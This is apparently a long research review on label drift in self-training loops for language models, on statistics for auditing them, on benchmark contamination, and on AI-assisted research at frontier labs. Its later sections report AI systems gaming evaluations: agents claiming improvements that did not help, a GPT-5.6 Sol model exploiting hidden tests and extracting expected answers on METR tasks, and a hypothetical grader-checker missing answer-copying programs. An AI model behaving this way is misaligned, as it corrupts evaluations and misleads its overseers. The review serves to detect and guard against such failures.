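| Measurement | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy, plotted beside the reward | Reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls | The exam is too small, or its settings changed |
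| Label accuracy on a sample | A fall larger than sampling error | The auditor makes mistakes, or the questions got harder |
| Share of invalid tasks in that sample | The share rises | The auditor rejects hard but sound questions |
| Share of questions in the few largest types | A few types take over | Measures based on wording miss disguised repeats |
| Most common final answer across different questions | One answer turns up far more often than it did in the base model | Similar questions can share an answer |
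| Distance from the base model's output probabilities | The distance keeps growing while held-out accuracy stalls | A model has to change to improve |

The samples for the label and validity checks should come from the questions that pass the filter, because the solver trains on those. In R-Zero's fifth round, the filtered questions were much worse than the full pool.

Held-out accuracy is the most important of the six, but a small test can rank two rounds in the wrong order. For a score near 50%, Verma gives a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way with 36 questions, 10 with 100, 4.4 with 500 and 3.1 with 1,000. One of Verma's models scored 66.7% on a trivia test of about 36 questions and 55.6% when the test had 500.

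Using the same questions every round makes smaller changes detectable. Suppose that, on a 1,000-question exam, a solver misses 50 questions it answered correctly a round earlier and correctly answers 30 it had missed. The score falls by only 2 points, which is within the 3.1-point margin. But if the solver's ability hadn't changed, those 80 results would split at least this unevenly only about 3% of the time.

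Measures of variety should be checked against question length. Yu and colleagues scored the variety of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions, and the score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps before rising again. The rise may not mean that variety recovered, because the questions became far longer over the same period. A 20-word question contains 19 two-word sequences and a 120-word question contains 119, so padding raises the score even if the mathematics stays the same. Length can also distort measures of difficulty. An untrained model got more of R-Zero's later questions wrong, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to verbosity, although they didn't test shortened versions.

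The held-out exam is better than the training questions for checking whether a solver's answers are converging, as when Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed solver gave nearly the same final answer to everything. If the questioner keeps writing one type of problem, a common answer on the training questions could be correct. The exam's questions don't change, so a sudden rise in one answer there must come from the solver.

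Distance from the base model, which Batjargal and Tomuro emphasised, is the weakest signal by itself. A loop that reloads its solver every round may instead measure distance from the previous round's copy, which hides steady movement away from the base model.

### Ordinary faults to rule out first

In Verma's experiments, training reward rose while held-out accuracy fell, in one case for 1,302 steps. Wrong pseudo-labels couldn't have caused these failures, because the rewards came from programs and answer keys.

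The prompt-format mismatch mentioned earlier is visible from the first training step, when many exam answers are badly formatted but no training answers are. Verma recommends storing a fingerprint of the exact prompt format with each run.

Training can also go wrong when a model uses tools such as a search engine. If the training code counts the text a tool returns as part of the model's own output, the model learns to recite retrieved passages and its exam score drops. Excluding that text from the update fixes this. A loop like Dr. Zero, which trains on searches, would need the same exclusion.

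A third cause is a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. In Verma's runs, the distance from the reference grew without limit and exam scores fell between about steps 100 and 300. Verma advises a penalty coefficient of at least 0.001. Replacing the reference with a newer copy of the model also keeps the measured distance small, but it does less to preserve the base model's abilities, so Verma prefers a stronger penalty or an earlier stop. R-Zero's coefficient is 0.01, ten times that minimum, and its solver still declined, because the penalty slows learning from good and bad labels alike.

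Exam settings can distort a model's score. One of Verma's models seemed broken when the exam cut its answers off at 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 and stricter rules for finding the final answer, it scored 90.5%, against 89.5% for its base model. In another test, a trained model led its base model by 16.7 points under one setting but trailed by 23.6 with extended reasoning switched on. The base model and every later round therefore need the same exam settings.

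The catalogue comes from one practitioner's runs on a few GPUs. It is a good list of faults to look for, but its thresholds may not apply to larger models or to models that train on tasks they write themselves.

### How large an audit has to be

The GPT-4o audit by Huang and colleagues, with 200 questions per round and 79%, 69% and 63% of labels correct, can serve as an example. If a share p of n sampled labels is correct, the 95% margin is about

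1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For the third round, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 200), or about 6.7 points, so GPT-4o would probably accept between 56% and 70% of all the labels in that round.

The difference between two rounds has a wider margin than either round's figure, because both figures are uncertain. The margins for 69% and 63% are 6.4 and 6.7 points, so the margin for their difference is √(6.4² + 6.7²), or about 9.3. The fall of 6 points is smaller than that, so these samples aren't enough to establish that the labels got worse between rounds two and three. The 16-point fall from 79% to 63% is clear, with a margin of 8.8. The 10-point fall from 79% to 69% only just exceeds its margin of 8.5.

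Comparing each round with round one catches a gradual decline sooner than comparing it with the previous round. An audit with 200 questions per round will usually detect a fall of about 13 points, but it would need around 1,000 to detect a 6-point fall about four times in five.

These margins account only for sampling error, which is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap between GPT-4o's and Gemini's figures for round three. Changing auditors partway through a run could create a false decline of that size or hide a real one, so a developer should keep one auditor throughout and have people check some of its verdicts.

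### Training on human-labelled data

Once an audit finds that the labels are getting worse, more votes from the same solver won't help much, and the loop needs information from outside. Huang and colleagues added it after the loop by training the solver from the end of each round on human-labelled mathematics problems. With the 4-billion-parameter model, this scored 2.35 points higher than training the base model on the same problems.

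The loop therefore seems to give later training a better starting point, even though some of its labels are wrong. But the looped model also received more training in total, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the 2.35 points came from the extra training alone.

Huang and colleagues also mixed the human-labelled problems with R-Zero's own questions during training. The mixture averaged 51.0 across the seven mathematics benchmarks, against 50.6 for human data alone. This lead comes entirely from the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems. Across the other six benchmarks, the mixture averaged 57.1 and human data alone 57.3. On general reasoning, the mixture scored 33.1 and human data alone 32.1. Huang and colleagues found that using human data after the loop worked better than mixing. They suggest that mixing may dilute the reliable labels, but they didn't test this explanation.

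### Guiding the loop with human examples

R-Few uses human data during the training loop. Yu and colleagues took 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions mined from the web. Each time the questioner writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five of these examples, chosen at random. The solver trains on the human and generated questions that it answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time, with extra weight on the human ones.

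The table gives averages over nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the full collection.

| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the collection | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the collection | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few's questions also stayed steady in length and variety. But "1%" is about 2,300 labelled questions and "5%" about 11,600, so the method needs more human work than the percentages suggest. SPICE, which uses documents instead, reported 51.4 for the smaller model and 55.4 for the larger, so R-Few is not clearly the better way to bring in outside material.

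The experiments don't show whether the human data matters in the questioner's prompt, in the solver's training, or in both, because Yu and colleagues didn't remove it from one while keeping it in the other. They did switch off the questioner's training, its initial practice at following the prompt format, and the difficulty filter, one at a time. Switching off the questioner's training hurt most, lowering the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 71.0 to 68.0.

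The choice of examples affects which subjects a model improves in. When Yu and colleagues took all the examples from one subject, the model usually gained most in that subject, and mathematics examples also helped with others. If held-out accuracy falls only in geometry, a developer could add geometry examples instead of a general mixture.

### Training for less time between relabelling

Developers can also limit how long the solver trains on one set of labels. Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, studied this in a system that reads text aloud with a chosen emotion, or with emphasis on chosen words. They trained it on a small set of labelled recordings, then labelled each remaining recording by finding the label with which the system best reproduced the sound. The system trained on all the recordings for 3, 10 or 50 passes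 before labelling them again.

With 50 training passes, the labels got worse in both tasks. When people had labelled emphasis in only 1% of the data, the system's score for finding emphasised words fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten passes gave the most reliable results, although three sometimes did better in later rounds. This is probably because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so short training ends before the system has learned many of the wrong labels.

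More frequent relabelling is not always safer. Shafayat and colleagues' solver voted on new labels at every training step and still collapsed. The speech system's labels had to fit real recordings, which made it harder for the system to agree on wrong ones. R-Zero, with fifteen steps between votes, has no such recordings to limit its errors.

Outside labels also helped only within a range. With 50 labelled recordings, the emotion labels didn't improve from round to round, and with 20% of the data labelled, further rounds didn't help in either task. Sanders and colleagues tested one small speech model, so the numbers of passes are a poor guide for language models.

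### A stopping rule and its cost

Sanders and colleagues also chose which round to keep by checking labels against held-out recordings with known answers. They then trained a new system from scratch on that round's labels, so that it wouldn't inherit errors from earlier rounds. A similar rule for a self-generated loop would have four steps:

1. Before round one, set aside about 1,000 questions with trusted answers and score the base model on them.
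2. After every round, score the solver on the same questions with the same settings, and save a copy of it.
3. If label accuracy has clearly fallen since round one, add outside labels before continuing.
4. Stop after two rounds in a row without a new best exam score, and return to the best copy.

In R-Zero, the label audit would have given a warning in round two, while the exam score was still rising. Stopping then would have missed the small gain in round three, so under this rule a bad audit leads to a correction rather than a stop. In Li and colleagues' ten-round rerun, the rule would have ended training after round five and returned to the round-three model, which scored 14.5 points higher than the round-ten model.

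In that case, two rounds are wasted and the solver can't train on 1,000 trusted questions, nearly half as many as in R-Few's smaller pool. The rule can also stop a loop that would have improved later. R-Quest's best score rose by only 0.28 points between round five and round ten, so stopping it at round five would have lost little, but a loop that improves slowly at first could lose more.

Choosing the round with the highest score also tends to overstate that round's accuracy. If five rounds all had a true accuracy of 50% and the errors in their exam scores were independent, the highest score on a 1,000-question exam would be about 1.8 points too high on average. Using the same questions for every round reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, so the final reported accuracy needs to come from a separate exam.

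### The same fault in agents that don't train

An agent loop can record progress when it has stagnated, even if the model's weights don't change. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent six attempts to improve a web app's sign-up pages. A simulator that the agent could not access estimated sign-ups from features such as page size and the number of steps. The same agent ran in three versions of the loop, which decided whether to keep a change based on the agent's own claim, a stronger model's judgment, or the simulator's estimate.

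| What decided | Accepted changes that didn't help | Best sign-up count | Final sign-up count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger judge | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The count started at 33.3, so every version made early progress. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 attempts across the three versions, but 56% of the changes had no effect or did harm. The loop accepted these claims without an outside check, so they worked like pseudo-labels. The judge read the complete files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts, but it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

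Park and Choi then tested a task whose requirements anyone could check by reading the page, such as including an email field. The judge didn't wrongly accept any changes there, while half of the changes accepted on the agent's own claim still didn't help. This suggests that a stronger model is a reasonable auditor for mathematics, where it can work through the question itself, but a poor one for goals that depend on how people respond.

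The outside check worked almost as well without detailed feedback. When the agent learned only whether the simulator had accepted its change, the final count averaged 110.0, versus 113.0 with full feedback.

Park and Choi also describe a real web service that ran an agent for six weeks. The agent's loop accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. There was no comparison group, so this is only an illustration.

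The controlled evidence is also weak. The paper is a draft reporting a pilot, with three runs per version and one agent model. Park and Choi chose how strongly each page feature affected the simulated users, which partly determines how often a judge goes wrong. They also widened their definition of a mistaken acceptance after drafting their plan. The original definition counted only changes with exactly zero effect. No version made any mistakes of that kind, because every unhelpful change that the loops accepted on the sign-up task did harm. Including harmful changes makes sense, but the result is no longer a clean test of a prediction. The simulator also wrongly counted removing the email verification step as an improvement, because more people signed up.

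## Testing whether a claimed gain is real

A claim that a training loop has improved a model needs an independent test, with tasks, answers and grading that the loop doesn't control. A developer also can't use the same test both to choose the best training round and to report the final score.

### What makes a check independent

Independence depends on who writes the tasks, supplies the answers, words the prompt and holds the exam, and on how often people reuse it.

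An exam written by the questioner would favour the problem types the solver has practised, and an answer key based on the solver's own votes would count its repeated errors as correct.

The wording of the prompt is easier to overlook. Suppose an exam accepts a final answer only if it is in a box. The base model counts correctly, writes "There are 21 such numbers" and scores 0. The training loop rewards boxed answers, so after one round the solver puts 21 in a box and scores 1, although it counts no better than before.

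Test questions can also leak into training if the loop has access to them. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes a loop in which the questioner's prompt included the test questions as examples not to repeat. In one round, most of the training tasks were exact copies of those questions.

A researcher who keeps changing a method in response to its scores on the same exam gradually fits the method to that exam. If 20 changes have no real effect and each has an independent 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

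### A loop that adapted to its own test

Schröder's November 2026 preprint documents most of these problems in one project. Schröder, of the company Swedish Embedded AB, is the only author, and the same people ran both the training and the tests, so the results need outside confirmation.

In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B writes short programs in Lua, a small programming language, and learns to predict what they print. An interpreter supplies the labels, as in Absolute Zero, so wrong labels can't explain a false gain.

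In the first of four series of experiments, Schröder initially scored the models on the loop's own test questions, and the scores improved. Most of the gain vanished when a neutral request replaced the loop's usual way of asking. The models had mainly adapted to the way the loop tested them.

An earlier exploratory experiment shows how a false gain can arise. The grader looked for answers in emphasised text and in numbers, but the base model put them in a code block, so most of the answers marked wrong contained exactly the right output. Schröder fixed the grader before training began. Otherwise, training would have taught the model where to put its answers, and its score would have risen as if it had learned Lua.

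Schröder then built a test outside the training loop. A script filled 25 program templates with varied values, and an interpreter ran the programs to get the correct answers. The final test contains 889 programs whose answers the base model had failed to predict in all four attempts.

### A separate examiner

From the second series on, a separate program called the examiner ran the exam. After each round, the training program gave it a list of the programs used in training and the location of the new model. The examiner loaded the model itself, removed any exam question that matched a listed program, and asked the model each remaining question once, in fixed wording. It returned only totals, so the training program had no record of which questions the model missed.

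Removing matches turned out to be necessary. In the second series, before the examiner did this, the model wrote programs identical to exam questions in three of the four runs. There were only four such programs, but a loop that writes thousands of short programs will sometimes write one from the exam by chance.

This arrangement protects the exam from the loop, but the exam can still influence the researcher's choices. Schröder had already published the exam file with the records of the first series and saw the total scores before designing each new series.

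The examiner also tested the base model twice. It answered the same 12 of the 889 questions correctly both times, so any difference between two models on this exam came from the models, not the testing software. On a separate test of 23 software repair tasks, the base model's results varied between random seeds as much as they differed from the trained models' results, so a small gain on that test would not be evidence of improvement.

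Server settings can also change a model's score. The base model answered 12 questions correctly when the server stored its intermediate results at full precision, and none under the server's default setting. A researcher who scored the base model under one setting and the trained model under the other would report a difference that training didn't cause.

### What a sign test can and can't show

The fourth series gave the best results. In each round, the model writes programs and predicts the output of each one four times. Programs it gets wrong at least once go into a pool, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on the whole pool. The pool holds 300 programs in round one, 900 in round two and 2,100 in round three. Schröder ran the series four times with different random seeds. The standard, set in advance, required each round to beat the one before in at least three of the four runs.

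The examiner compares two models with a sign test, the same kind of calculation used earlier for the solver that lost 50 questions and gained 30. The test counts the questions only the newer model gets right (wins) and those only the older one gets right (losses). The weakest comparison in the series had 67 wins and 36 losses. Two equally good models would produce at least 67 wins in those 103 questions about 0.15% of the time. A comparison passes if this probability is below 5%. All twelve passed, so the series met its standard.

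The sign test assumes that each question is separate evidence, but the 889 questions came from only 25 templates. A model that learns how one Lua function works may start to answer every question built on it correctly. Suppose an exam has 900 questions, 36 from each template. A new model gains all the questions from two templates and loses half of those from a third, for 72 wins and 18 losses. By the sign test, a split this lopsided would have less than a one in a hundred million chance of occurring if the two models were equally good. But the test counts 90 separate changes when only three templates changed, one of them for the worse.

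The examiner therefore also calculates an interval that groups questions by template. Each question scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for no change. For each template, the examiner adds up how far its questions' scores lie from the overall average. With G templates and n questions,

standard error = √( G ÷ (G − 1) × sum of the squared template totals ) ÷ n

In the invented example, the average gain is 6 points with a standard error of about 6, so the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 18 points. This grouped interval includes a decline, even though the sign test gives overwhelming evidence of improvement.

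On Schröder's exam, the gains in rounds one and two were still clear after grouping. In round three, only one of the four runs had an interval entirely above zero, and two did under a more lenient one-sided version. By that measure, the series would not have met its own standard.

Random seeds are another source of noise. Schröder retrained the final model from each run on the same data with a new seed. One retrained model beat its original by 87 questions to 57, which passes the sign test even though only the seed had changed. On a later exam, the retrained models averaged 16.9% accuracy and the originals 16.7%. The sign test can therefore show that two particular models differ, but it takes several training runs to show that a method helps. Four runs are few, because even if a method made no difference, all four would improve by chance one time in sixteen.

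### An exam built from the base model's failures

Another flaw in the exam inflated the first round's gain. Almost all the questions were ones the base model got wrong, so a trained model could gain hundreds of correct answers but lose at most 12. Any change in which questions a model gets right would look like progress.

After the fourth series, Schröder had the examiner write a new exam of 2,340 programs from 78 templates, without selecting questions based on how the base model answered them. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the four runs.

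| | Base model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original exam | 1.3% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 24.6% |
| Fresh exam | 8.3% | 8.7% | 13.8% | 16.7% |

Round one raised scores by nearly 12 points on the original exam and by 0.4 on the fresh one (interval −1.6 to 2.3). The base model had answered 194 of the fresh questions correctly and missed 2,146. After round one, the average model got about 72 of those 194 wrong and about 82 of the 2,146 right, a net gain of about ten questions. An exam made only of the missed questions would have included the 82 gains but not the 72 losses.

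The gains carried over in rounds two and three, averaging 5.0 points (interval 2.6 to 7.9) in round two and 2.9 points (1.1 to 5.0) in round three. The series still failed the standard set for the fresh exam, which required a gain in every round. However, accuracy doubled over three rounds, which is good evidence that the training taught the model something.

The fresh exam isn't completely independent either, because its templates include the original ones and many of its questions resemble programs used in training. Schröder hasn't released the exam or the script that generated it, so other researchers can't repeat this part of the study, though they can rescore the original exam. An examiner rewritten from the published description produced the same decision on all twelve comparisons.

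### Did repeating the loop help?

A model may improve over a training loop only because it has seen more data by the end. To test whether the repetition itself helps, Schröder had the base model write and select 2,100 programs in one go and trained a new copy on them once. This model scored 14.6% on the fresh exam, against 16.7% for a model trained over three rounds on the same amount of data.

Three rounds of training gained 8.4 points, while a single run on the base model's own programs gained 6.3. The interval for the 2.1-point difference runs from −0.2 to 4.6, so the test is inconclusive. The three-round version also used 57% more training steps in total, which may account for some of the difference. The main reason to repeat the loop is that a better model might write better training tasks for its successor, and the study doesn't show that this happens.

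The amount of data had a clearer effect. A single run on 900 of the base model's programs scored 12.4%, 2.2 points below the run on 2,100, and the interval for that difference (0.4 to 4.3 points) excludes zero.

All these scores come from models that answer directly, without writing out their reasoning first. With reasoning switched on, the untrained base model answered at least 47.3% of the fresh exam correctly. So the loop didn't teach the model to solve problems that the base model couldn't already solve with reasoning. Faster direct answers could still be useful, because reasoning takes longer and costs more.

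### The same approach on other work

Schröder also tested the larger system behind this loop on repairing code in software repositories. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on successful repairs by a 27-billion-parameter model, which is easier than learning from its own work because the examples come from a stronger model. On an earlier test used to choose among versions, the trained model solved 24.5 of 46 tasks on average, against 19.7 for its base model. On a separate set of 46 tasks reserved for the final check, it solved 23.0, against 20.0. The lead shrank from 4.8 tasks to 3.0, and choosing the best version on the first test had probably inflated the lead there. The trained model won 18 groups of tasks and lost 12. If the two models were equally good, a sign test would give an 18% chance of a result at least that favorable.

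In another experiment, a 27-billion-parameter agent trained on its own attempts at repository repairs, firmware and mechanical design. Two rounds in a row produced a version that seemed better than the one before. But the base model's original score came from a test on older server software, which had cut off some of its attempts. When the base model was retested on the new software, neither version beat it. The base model also solved about nine in ten of the test tasks, which left little room to measure an improvement.

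These results mean that the Lua gain can't be treated as a gain on practical software work. They don't rule out the approach for agents, because the training sets were small and faults in the surrounding software interfered with some tests.

### One base model, two scores

Researchers can also disagree about a gain when they use the same public benchmarks. As the ten-round comparison showed, the size of R-Zero's gain depends on which team's score for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base is used as the baseline. The table lists the scores that Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues report on the same seven mathematics benchmarks.

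| Benchmark | Base model, R-Zero paper | Base model, R-Quest paper | After R-Zero, R-Zero paper | After R-Zero, R-Quest paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 45.70 | 47.34 | 57.27 | 54.84 |
| Minerva | 38.24 | 51.84 | 52.94 | 54.78 |
| MATH | 68.20 | 74.20 | 79.60 | 76.20 |
| GSM8K | 87.79 | 88.63 | 92.12 | 92.42 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.04 | 39.11 | 44.59 | 42.37 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.30 | 11.35 | 9.60 | 12.29 |
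| AIME 2024 | 6.70 | 10.73 | 13.40 | 10.83 |
| Average | 42.57 | 46.17 | 49.93 | 49.10 |

Huang and colleagues report a gain of 6.49 points from R-Zero. That figure matches the trained model's average of 49.07, which they give elsewhere, rather than the 49.93 in their main results. Li and colleagues reran R-Zero with its released code and found a gain of 2.93 points. The trained models scored about the same in both papers, so nearly all the difference between the two gains comes from the untrained model's score.

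More than half of the 3.6-point difference between the base scores comes from Minerva, where the two scores are 13.6 points apart. This is unlikely to be chance, because both teams had the model give its most probable answer on Minerva instead of sampling one at random. The difference probably comes from the prompt, the software or the grading.

Huang and colleagues graded answers with GPT-4o, and Li and colleagues used Qwen3-32B. If GPT-4o were simply stricter, it should have lowered the trained model's Minerva score as well, but the two papers' scores for that model are only 1.8 points apart. If grading does explain the difference in base-model scores, GPT-4o must have rejected base-model answers for a fault that training removed, such as an unusual way of writing the final answer. Part of the reported gain would then be a change of format, as in the example of the boxed 21.

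Neither team tested this, and the cause remains unknown. Grading both teams' saved answers with both graders would show how much the grader matters.

A gain is meaningful only if the same team scored both models in the same way. Li and colleagues measured R-Quest at 51.64, 5.47 points above the base model. Subtracting Huang and colleagues' base score instead would give a gain of 9.07 points.

### How public benchmarks lose their independence

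Even a benchmark written by people outside the training loop can become a poor check if its scores are used to choose which version of a model to report. Li and colleagues report each method's best round out of five, judged by scores on the benchmarks themselves. They choose that round separately for mathematics, general reasoning and code, so one method's three results may come from three different versions of the solver. This affects the comparison with the base model most, because the base model has only one score. Comparisons between methods are affected less when each method has the same number of rounds. R-Quest's lead over R-Zero in mathematics doesn't depend on the choice, since all ten of R-Quest's rounds scored above R-Zero's best.

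Repeated use of the same benchmarks across a field has a similar effect. R-Zero, R-Diverse and R-Quest all report results on the same seven mathematics benchmarks, and each later team knew which earlier designs had scored well. Methods can become better suited to those benchmarks than to mathematics in general, even if no one trains on the questions.

The most direct problem is contamination, where the test questions appear in a model's training data. Before a model starts writing its own tasks, it has already been trained on a large part of the public internet, which may include those questions and their answers. Training on self-written tasks could then raise the test score by making the model recall the answers more reliably.

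OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents contamination and faulty tests in a benchmark that OpenAI itself released. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of a problem, and its fix has to pass tests it can't see.

For the February 2026 audit, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test, for example, failed any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

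The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were audited, which were ones o3 had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. If the other tasks were all sound, a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one of these, it recalled an option called `edit_only` from the project's release notes. The tests required that option, but the description didn't clearly ask for it. A faulty test can therefore favour a contaminated model, because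 a model that has seen the original fix knows the details needed to pass.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Others also switched, including the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, which announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would use the new benchmark.

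OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of those. Some have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, and on others a model may have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement.

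OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, but it doesn't name a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which is still in use. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still gives results on 484 of its 500 tasks.

### How to judge a claim

These checks start with the ones that need only a careful reading of the paper and end with those that need new experiments.

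1. Write the claim as a comparison between two models on a named exam. "Better than the base model", "better than one training run on the same amount of data" and "still improving after ten rounds" are different claims, and each needs different evidence.

2. Find out who wrote the exam questions and who supplied the answers. If the loop did either, the result is a training score, and the claim has no independent support yet.

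3. Check that the same team scored both models with the same prompt, grader and settings. Then look up the base model's score in other papers. If the scores differ by about as much as the claimed gain, the size of the gain is uncertain.

4. Find out how the researchers chose the round and the final design. If they used the exam they report, look for a result from a round they fixed in advance or from an exam they drew up afterwards. Check also that they didn't build the exam from the base model's mistakes.

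5. Look for exam questions in the training data. For a loop, this means comparing the exam with the tasks that the questioner wrote, including versions with different wording or numbers. For a public benchmark, prefer questions published after the base model's training data ends.

6. Read some of the answers that the exam marked wrong, from both models. This takes an hour or two and can reveal answers that were correct but in the wrong format, and tests that reject good solutions.

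7. Compare the gain with the noise. The researchers should have scored the base model more than once, trained with several random seeds and grouped related questions when calculating the interval. If one seed produced the whole gain, repeat the training before drawing a conclusion.

8. Test simpler ways to get the same result. Train the base model once on the same number of tasks for the same number of steps, and try the untrained model with reasoning switched on. If either does as well, the repeated rounds may be unnecessary.

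9. Test the model on private tasks of the kind it is meant for, written by someone who had no part in the loop. If the gain appears only on tasks like those it practised, limit the claim to them.

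## What unnoticed drift would mean at frontier AI companies

Most of the loops described so far trained models of 10 billion parameters or fewer, which a small research group can retest if it doubts a result. The companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models, publish much less about their training. Whether drift could go unnoticed at these companies depends on how much of the training and checking their models already do.

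### What the companies disclose

According to Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and a Claude judge decides which staff coding sessions count as successful.

Anthropic doesn't disclose in that post how many of Claude's training tasks Claude writes, or how many of the graders, the programs and models that score its attempts. The 80% presumably includes code for graders. An engineer who writes a grader with Claude's help and then tests it is much better placed to notice drift than a developer whose loop labels thousands of questions that nobody reads. The figures don't establish that any frontier model trains in a self-generated loop like R-Zero's, and outsiders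 can't easily find out whether one does. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, where AI works with no person in the loop. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work had reached level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. At level 4, Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 3, Claude does large pieces under close direction, and more than 90% of the work was at that level or higher.

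Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The ratings therefore resemble pseudo-labels, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. More than 64% of the work sits at level 3, just below the cutoff for the 26%. If the rating model became slightly more lenient about what counts as "most of a task", the 26% could rise considerably even if the work hadn't changed.

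METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, interviewed Anthropic's staff between August and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the staff said research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. Their account fits Anthropic's statement that none of the measured work has reached level 5, but it can't confirm the 26%.

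### Trusting a model too much

Drift at these companies could be dangerous if it leads them to rely on a score that is too high. Suppose a company trains a model to find faults in graders, using labels from an earlier version of the same model. The new model agrees with 95% of the labels, so the company lets it approve graders with little human review. If both versions overlook programs that copy the expected answer from a file, the score is still 95%, and the new model approves graders that accept those programs.

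Such a mistake could last longer in safety research than in a product. Customers complain when a program crashes, but nobody outside the company depends on a test for dangerous behaviour enough to notice when a fault in it makes a model look safer than it is.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open safety problem, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor would alone, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. Anthropic reported that the agents reached 97% over 800 cumulative hours, but that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents weren't working on tasks they had written themselves, but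 the result still shows why safety results need to be tested outside the rubric that produced them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two cases are very few, and researchers who have already answered a question their own way may be hard to please. Still, a grader that only checked whether the experiments ran might well have passed both results.

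### Missing a danger threshold

Companies promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain abilities, so a test that scores a model too low could delay those safeguards. METR ran into a version of this problem in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

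GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's (2026) estimate depends on how it counts such attempts.

| Cheating attempts counted as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
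|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. The lowest may be too low because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. The highest includes work the model didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR still judged that the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing ones, and that it fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

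Anyone who builds an automatic grader faces the same choice as METR did. When a grader misses a cheat, it counts the attempt as a success, and training then reinforces the cheating.

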